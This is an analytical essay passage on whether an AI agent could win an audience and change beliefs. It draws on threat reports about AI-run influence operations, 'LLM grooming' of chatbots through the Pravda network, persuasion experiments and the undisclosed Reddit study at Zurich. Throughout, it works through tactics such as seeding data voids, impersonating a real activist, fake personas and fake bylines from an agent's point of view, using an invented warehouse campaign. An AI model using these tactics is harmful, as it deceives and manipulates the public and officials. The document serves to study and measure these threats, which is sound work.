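The simplest way for an agent without followers to reach readers is to reply to a popular post. Its reply may appear far down, since *In Bad Faith* found that replies from verified accounts on X rank well above the others. But the person who wrote the post may still read it, and sometimes that is the person the agent wants to reach. OpenAI describes scammers who replied to Facebook posts about golf to reach American men in their forties who worked in medicine. An agent could reply to a councillor's post about traffic in the same way, and only the councillor would need to read it.

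An AI could also try to get a popular account to spread its message. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's posts criticising the United States. An influencer who responds to such encouragement can carry the message to people who have chosen to follow them. Here again, people were using the AI, and the attempt is not evidence that the influencer posted anything different.

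Search engines and chatbots can also provide an audience, because people ask them questions and tend to read the answers. Fabricated stories from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign, have appeared in Google search results. The best-known case involving chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the articles might be meant for AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Text from the sites could enter a model's training data, or a chatbot could find it while searching the web.

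How well this works is in dispute. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues then tested four chatbots for a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk their claims.

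The questions probably explain part of the difference. NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests to write up a false claim as true, so its result is a better measure of how chatbots behave under pressure than of how often ordinary users would see the claim. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly when a question concerned something reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attributed the references to these gaps in coverage, often called data voids, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. Both tests used chatbots from 2025, so current rates may differ.

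If the data-void explanation is right, flooding the web with articles about a famous war is mostly a waste of effort, because chatbots can find better sources. An agent would have a better chance with a planning dispute in a small town, where there may be only two or three pages about a proposed warehouse. It could add another on a free website or forum, and a chatbot might well use that page when a resident asks about lorry traffic, although no study has tested a case like this. The number of people reached would then depend on how many residents ask.

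## What reports on AI-assisted influence operations found

AI companies and social networks regularly publish reports on the influence operations they have caught. These reports are the best record of what happens when people use AI to win an audience on real platforms. In nearly all cases, people, often working for a government or a paying client, set the goals and used AI as a tool. A few campaigns in 2026 let AI agents run the accounts.

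### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely tell how many people an operation persuaded, so they rate how far its content spread. Most use a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. The invented warehouse campaign can illustrate the scale's six categories.

1. The content stays within one community on one platform. The agent's accounts complain about the warehouse in a single Facebook group, and nobody repeats the complaints elsewhere.
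2. The content spreads through one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform. A cycling group and a parents' group on Facebook start discussing the warehouse too.
3. The content reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news outlets pick it up. The local radio station reports the rumour about lorry routes.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. The town's member of parliament repeats the rumour.
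6. The content leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. The council postpones its vote.

The categories don't measure audience size. A video with a million views in one community on TikTok stays in Category One, while a rumour that a small radio station repeats to 500 listeners reaches Category Four. The categories also don't show whether anyone changed their mind, which Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents as an advantage because analysts can rate an operation without measuring changes in people's behaviour. Only Category Six comes close to leverage, and an operation can reach it by calling for violence even if nobody responds.

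According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for operations that don't need wide exposure. An agent that won over one councillor through private messages would stay in Category One, unless somebody could trace the councillor's vote to the messages.

### The main cases side by side

An AI company sees the requests people send to its model while preparing an operation, but can't follow the material once they post it. A social network sees the accounts and posts, but often can't tell which model wrote the posts. The two kinds of report are therefore more useful when read together.

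The first five cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The next four come from three OpenAI reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October). The last two come from Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) and the New York Times investigation by Frenkel and colleagues.

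| Operation and operator | What the AI did | Accounts | Measured reach | Breakout category | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news network, run by the advertising agency LKM Company | Wrote and rewrote articles | About 70 websites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement | 2 | Its own sites and accounts |
| Malaysian election platform, run by the Turkish company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Built the software and rewrote news | About 1,000 on X | No verified figure | 2 | Its own accounts, with artificial views |
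| Bangladeshi video pipeline, run by one person | Wrote fake news in batches | Several video channels, total unknown | No figure | 3 | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, no advertising reported |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Planned the campaign and wrote reports and speeches | About 300 | No figure | 3 | Accounts that the operator funded |
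| Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic, with a Russian-speaking coordinator | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | A radio station and Telegram channels | No audience figure | 4 | Existing media |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", both probably Chinese | Wrote comments and made images | Fake accounts on X, total unknown | Little or no engagement | 1 | Free posts |
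| International Burke Institute, Russian operators | Wrote posts and made logos | 24 accounts and pages on Meta's platforms, about a dozen Telegram channels | Mostly 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low 3 | Partly paid, with about $6,400 of advertisements |
| "Dark Clark", Russian operators | Wrote internal reports and fake leaked documents | A front research centre with real staff | News coverage, according to the operators | 5 | Existing media and the research centre |
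| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators | Edited and pitched articles, wrote comments | Seven fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | About 4 | Existing media |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans | Opened and ran accounts, according to US officials | 35 on Meta's platforms | About 79,400 followers | None | Free posts, no advertising reported |
| IntelEye, an Israeli company | Ran accounts | Thousands according to officials, about 1,000 according to the company | Little, according to the company | None | Accounts the company says it bought |

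The category for Bogus Bylines is an estimate based on Nimmo's definitions. Meta and the Times don't use the scale, so the last two rows have no category.

### Large output, small audiences

These operations produced a lot of material but did not gain many readers. LKM Company's sites published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 per site, and most got little visible response from real people. The company used Claude to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different countries, and credited the results to invented journalists. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo within three minutes of each other, which exposed the coordination. Anthropic banned the operator before the sites had time to build an audience, so the case is better evidence about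 new websites than about established networks.

The Malaysian platform's own figures were much higher, but Anthropic could not verify them. The operator loaded census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies and used Claude to build dashboards for controlling the fake accounts. A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The dashboard for one senior official recorded figures in the millions. Even if these figures are accurate, many of the viewers were probably software, and possibly all of them were.

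The Bangladeshi operation is closer to what an agent without money might do. One person ran it from a rural district to support the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. One program prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 rounds. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. Anthropic describes the system as semi-autonomous, but a person had chosen the party, the audience and the procedure that the software repeated. The operator used 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

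Anthropic put this operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence that the material reached anyone beyond those channels' own audiences, and it put the Malaysian platform in Category Two on similar grounds, so a difference of one category probably means very little.

The lowest ratings went to operations that stayed on one platform. Someone in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of 50, and used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets reached real people. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the two Chinese campaigns, one criticising American data centres and the other tariffs. Some accounts linked to the tariff campaign had few or no followers, much like the weaker accounts in OpenAI's Fish Food case.

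In all of these cases, people used AI as a tool. AI had a slightly larger role in a 2025 case described by Anthropic, in which a company that sold influence to political clients ran about 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a real user's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed, probably this one, to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before.

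### Why existing media reached further

Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. The clearest example is Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in Bangui. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station. A Russian-speaking coordinator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded as if a local journalist had written them. The coordinator's team also got material onto the national broadcaster in return for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

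A radio station already has listeners, so its material doesn't depend on recommendation feeds or sharing to reach people. However, Anthropic gives no listener figures for the station. When it compared Claude's output with what Russian state outlets had published, the matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast on air. The finding about state media is therefore based on the type of outlet rather than a count of people reached. State ownership may not be essential, since Anthropic's examples of far-reaching channels include satellite and shortwave radio, which in its case studies belonged to an Iranian opposition movement in exile.

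In October, OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The operators of Bogus Bylines managed this without owning any outlets. They invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and offered their articles to editors. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in small and medium-sized outlets, mostly ones covering international affairs. They averaged six or seven a month. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch the articles.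 Their cover was not very good. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran.

Sending an article to an editor costs nothing, so this case is relevant to unpaid influence. People ran Bogus Bylines, but an AI agent could plausibly write an article, find an editor's address and send a pitch itself. It would still have to satisfy the editor, who might want a phone call or proof of identity. OpenAI's count of articles doesn't show how many people read them.

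In February 2025, OpenAI described an earlier case in which a Chinese actor placed long articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets. Some of the articles carried the name of a Chinese company, so not all of this activity depended on inventing an independent writer.

Dark Clark received the highest rating. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators controlled a "Social Research Center" through a fake persona named Mia Clark and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. It recruited local people who apparently didn't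 know they were working for Russians, and who produced much of its published research.

Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for an unidentified superior, so its Category Five rating is hard to credit to AI. In May 2024, none of the five operations that OpenAI disrupted had rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark's unwitting staff and media coverage probably explain more of the rise from Two to Five than AI does.

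The UAE operation tried to reach officials directly. Besides running about 300 fake influencer accounts, the operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, partly under the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. In its overview, Anthropic refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but in the detailed case study it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The case study's version is safer to rely on. If diplomats did hear the testimony, the operation's most important success depended little on how widely its posts spread.

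### Followers with and without advertising

Meta gives follower counts for twelve networks it removed. The table below covers the nine in Meta's numbered case studies and shows what some of them spent on advertisements. The other three, all linked to Russian organisations, had at most about 20,000 followers each. The totals in the table combine followers across Facebook pages, groups and Instagram accounts, so they may count some followers twice.

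| Network | Accounts, pages and groups | Followers, at most | Advertising reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | About $100 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 38 | 189,600 | About $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 | None |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | None |
| Russia, aimed at Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | 64,600 | About $27,600 |
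| Iran, aimed at Africa | 48 | 17,400 | None |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | About $1,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 | None |
| Russia, International Burke Institute | 24 | 400 | About $6,400 |

In this small group of operations, advertising spending does not predict follower numbers. The Burke Institute's operators spent about $16 per follower on Meta's platforms, although their Telegram channels did much better. The Israeli network had the most followers and spent almost nothing. It used clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main accounts' posts and make them look popular, a method its operators called "Mother-Child".

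Advertising can also help an operation reach people for free later. The network from France and Spain ran patriotic advertisements with no obvious political content, which attracted followers without breaking Meta's rules on political advertising. It then posted political material to those followers at no extra cost.

A network can collect tens of thousands of followers without buying advertisements, which is encouraging for an agent without money. But these networks may have had other expenses. Meta's figures leave out staff, purchased accounts and the services that several networks used to hide their locations. Some operators may also have bought followers. People used AI as a tool in most of these networks, so the totals are weak evidence of what an agent could achieve alone.

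### Campaigns that agents ran

The Times investigation, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), offers more direct evidence. It reports that AI agents handled every stage of some campaigns, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. Officials attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to governments and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

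According to the officials, almost 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. The accounts shared memes, attacked the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta's report describes 35 Iranian accounts that did the same things and had about 79,400 followers. The officials say the accounts were active in the first half of 2026, when most of the actions in Meta's report also took place.

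These are almost certainly the same network, so its followers should be counted only once. Meta doesn't mention agents running it. That claim comes from unnamed officials and security researchers.

If they are right, this is the best evidence so far that agents can attract an audience on free accounts. The 31 Instagram accounts had an average of about 2,600 followers. But a state backed the agents, and the operators routed their traffic through American and Canadian internet addresses. Some people may also have followed the accounts only for the memes.

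Meta's general assessment is more cautious than the Times investigation. Meta said in August that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents on a large scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still limited full automation. Both accounts could be true if agent-run campaigns exist but remain rare.

IntelEye's case is harder to interpret because the company and the officials disagree about what happened. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The agents joined discussions about Israel's coming election and posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company doesn't run influence campaigns and was testing how people might misuse models with weak safeguards. He also said the agents left comments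 to boost engagement, with little success.

Posting on both sides would make sense in a test or in an attempt to inflame an argument. The disagreement over the accounts matters more here, because an agent without money would need to open its own. IntelEye's agents did that if they opened thousands of accounts themselves, but if IntelEye bought the accounts, as Sellek says, the agents only had to run them. Sellek has an obvious reason to play down the campaign, and the official spoke anonymously, so neither version is conclusive.

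In another of Anthropic's cases, people working for media linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist in private conversations. The agent was on a shared platform called Viktor, which ran on Claude. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, copy the activist's style and talk to the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented news story to more than 30 contacts at once.

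Stored instructions let Viktor produce content without a person directing each session, although a committee reviewed the work and the agent still served its operators' aims. Anthropic rated the operation as Category Two, a rating that doesn't measure whether any of the contacts believed what they read. A message to 30 people that seems to come from a friend could matter more than a post that thousands scroll past.

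### The 2026 US midterm elections

Before the November 2026 midterms, some US officials worried that campaigns run by AI agents would target American voters. A month after the vote, there seems to be no public finding on whether this happened or had any effect.

It may be too early to know how well these operations worked. US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 presidential election in 2025, but the press didn't report its conclusions until September 2026. In *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, Matishak (2026) reported that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that the agencies found no evidence of successful interference. The news report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish that the campaigns changed nobody's mind.

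Fewer people may also have been looking for influence campaigns this time. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation before the vote between the federal government and its state and industry partners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes cuts to federal efforts against foreign disinformation. A lack of reported campaigns would therefore be weaker evidence that none took place than it was in earlier elections.

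### How far to trust these reports

Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes threat reports as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics. The reports cover only detected operations, which can badly distort the picture. Suppose 100 operations run in a year and 20 win a real audience. If investigators catch 40 of the 80 failures but only two of the successes, about 5% of published cases will be successes, when the true rate is 20%. The error could also go the other way, because popular accounts attract more scrutiny. Nobody outside the undetected operations knows which error is more common.

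Open-weight models make the gap larger. Anthropic and OpenAI can study requests to their own services, but not what people do with a downloaded model on a private computer. According to the Times, the agent-run campaigns used open-weight models. AI companies' reports therefore probably omit many of the most autonomous operations, leaving social networks to find them from how the accounts behave.

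Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so its report may make the average operation look more sophisticated than it is. Many of the operations ended early, which may make their potential reach look smaller than it was. Anthropic broke up the French network before it had an audience, and nobody knows how many readers it would have had after two more years.

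The publishers also have interests in what they report. AI companies want to show that they catch misuse, and Meta has a reason to stress that its detection still works. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns against data centres, which its business needs, and false claims about ChatGPT's security. The findings may still be right, and some have support from more than one organisation. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared information, and Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner's investigators. But outsiders usually can't check the private account data behind a company's conclusions.

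Operators also exaggerate, since they have a strong incentive to make a campaign sound effective when they report to a boss. Much of what OpenAI learned about the October campaigns' successes came from the operators' reports on their own work, including a claim to have drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament.

Even an accurate follower count can overstate how many people an operation attracted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series describes an X account called Focus Lens News, which had 17,000 followers. Someone had created it in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then left it silent until 2024. OpenAI thought the operators had probably taken over an abandoned account, in which case many of the followers had never chosen to follow Focus Lens News.

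A real, interested follower may still not change their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess digital influence is to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. This is close to Dahl's subtraction, and follower counts can't show what people would have done otherwise. For the Iranian network, researchers would need to check whether its American followers went on to vote, donate or protest differently from similar people who never saw the accounts.

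## How far AI changes what people believe

Experiments can measure changes in belief directly. The main experiments on AI persuasion have had more than 100,000 participants in total, most of whom had a text conversation with a model instructed to change their minds. Researchers chose which side the model argued, so the results indicate how well an AI agent could argue for a cause, but not whether it would take one up by itself.

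### How to read a persuasion effect

In a typical experiment, each participant rates their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigns them at random either to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

persuasion effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

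If residents who talked to an AI about the warehouse ended at 58 out of 100 against it, and the control group ended at 50, the effect would be 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the control group shows roughly what the others would have thought without talking to the AI. This calculation is Dahl's subtraction applied to beliefs instead of actions.

An average shift of 8 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. Some studies instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, so 8 points means eight more supporters in every hundred people. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on the scale counts as a new supporter but barely changes the average, so ranking studies by the size of their reported effects can mislead.

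### The large experiments of 2025

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change was still measurable two months later. Researchers then studied political persuasion by AI, with much larger samples.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, while those with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

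Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation. This is useful to an agent because showing someone a post is much easier than starting a conversation, although the researchers paid these participants to read the message.

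The team also tested what makes a model persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one. Instructions had a larger effect. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

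The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change opinion most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the opinion change produced by Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. An agent could run Llama 3.1 8B for little more than the price of electricity. Copying the whole method would cost far more, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with recruited participants.

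A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether AI could change how people felt about candidates in real elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and were randomly assigned a chatbot for one candidate or the other (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The US experiment had 2,306 participants and took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. About a third of the US effect remained a month later (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

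The chatbots did much better elsewhere, moving opposition voters by about 10 points in tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, while few people have a settled view on psychedelics law. A planning dispute over a warehouse is probably more like the ballot measure, so an agent might do better there than in a presidential race, though none of these experiments tested a local issue.

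### Persuasive models and false claims

In the British experiments, fact-checking software that the team had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated which combination of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average condition made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate.

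Rand, a senior author on both studies, suspects that a model pushed to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the election experiments, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. The false claims don't seem to hurt the persuader either. In a later set of experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An agent that invented lorry counts for the warehouse might face no consequences in a private chat, but it would run a greater risk at a council meeting, where the developer's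 traffic consultant could correct the numbers in public.

### Newer models against skilled people

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Claude, from late 2024 and early 2025, with videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive.

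Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They asked whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. The models raised the share of supporters by 20 points on average, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models shifted views by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx also found substantial influence when 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six leading models.

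Telling an AI to rely on facts now looks less like a general way to make it more persuasive than earlier research suggested. Those instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Participants changed their opinions more in conversations that urged a specific step, such as calling a representative, while explicit sources and numbers made no clear difference. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the pattern may partly reflect which participants were already being persuaded.

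An advertisement is a fairly weak comparison for AI because it can't reply to people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with much more skilled human persuaders, and offered the best of these people prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on attitudes compared with a control conversation.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
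|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
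| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The best individual, a coached debater, achieved an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The models' faster, longer replies explain much of the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. An agent pretending to be a local resident would have to accept similar limits, because people will notice a neighbour who answers instantly with 300 words. The results from the restricted models are therefore a better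 guide to what it could do. Matching a world-class debater is still impressive, especially for software that can hold hundreds of such conversations at once.

The effects had mostly faded when the team surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would do best to reach people shortly before a decision, or to keep talking to them. Nobody in these experiments repeated the same conversation week after week, as someone attached to an AI might, so it is unclear whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

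| Study | Participants | What the points measure | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | Average rating | 9.4 on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 | Average rating of candidates | 1.5 to 3.9 among opponents | About a third after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | Average rating of candidates | About 10 among opponents | No figure |
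| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 5,198 in the US | Share who support a policy | About 13 | About 5 after five weeks |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, first experiment | 12,988 in the US | Share who support a policy | 14 to 20 | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 in the UK | Average rating | About 13 | 1.9 after five to ten months |

All of these figures are about opinions, and changing what people do is a separate problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on their actions.

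### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test much closer to the situation of an AI agent without money. They used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, without telling them it was AI. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes or seriously challenges their view.

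The team tried 34 accounts, according to Ho (2025). Within two weeks, 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users without telling the account holder. The other 13 carried on. The Decoder reported that the AI posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas. It gave the AI's success rate as 17% to 18%, compared with about 3% for human users.

Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, so the higher rates must have been calculated from a smaller total, perhaps one that counts discussions or leaves some comments out. If the human rate counts every comment, 7.7% is the fairer comparison, and it is still more than twice the human rate.

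Another reason for caution is that people on this forum have asked to hear the other side, which makes them unusually open to persuasion. Posters can award a delta for a good argument that didn't change their minds, and a delta doesn't show what they believed a month later. The researchers also didn't assign posts at random to AI and human commenters, so the AI may have answered easier posts. Some of the AI's comments relied on invented experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Moving personal stories may have won deltas that the arguments alone would not have.

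The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum, and whether it could serve its purpose if they didn't.

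The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then said it was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The evidence therefore comes from a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that never went through the usual checks.

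Even so, the experiment provides evidence that the paid surveys can't, because people on a free forum conceded points to the AI without being paid or knowing about the experiment. The researchers read every comment before posting it, but they said they did this to screen for harm and wrote none of the comments themselves. An agent could therefore probably have produced similar arguments without them.

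### Why effects may shrink outside the laboratory

Participants in most of these experiments were paid. In the contest with the debaters, they received about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Very few people would spend that long on a stranger's views about planning policy without being paid.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. At 14%, a 13-point effect would shrink to less than 2 points, but the question was about YouTube video advertisements, so it is only a rough guide to chatbots. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that people from a survey panel were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through advertisements on Meta, Facebook's parent company.

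Some evidence suggests that participants' interest and changes of opinion were real. Participants in the 2025 British experiments kept talking well after they could have left with their fee. Some participants in the 2026 experiments reported their changed opinion again months later, which they would be unlikely to do if they had merely told researchers what they wanted to hear.

Each participant also heard from only one persuader. In a real dispute, the warehouse developer would send leaflets of its own, and might use an equally capable AI. The effects may have faded partly because participants met counterarguments in everyday life, but the follow-up surveys can't distinguish this from ordinary forgetting. The small shifts in the US presidential race, where voters had heard both sides for months, also fit the idea that opposing messages limit persuasion, but they don't test it, because the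 American voters differed from the Canadians and Poles in many other ways.

The largest obstacle may be getting people to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta that offered people $1 to chat with a bot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In the invented warehouse campaign, the agent's posts reached 20,000 residents. At the same rate, the agent would talk to about 177 of them. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on the share of opponents, the agent would win over about nine people, far fewer than the 400 assumed in the invented case.

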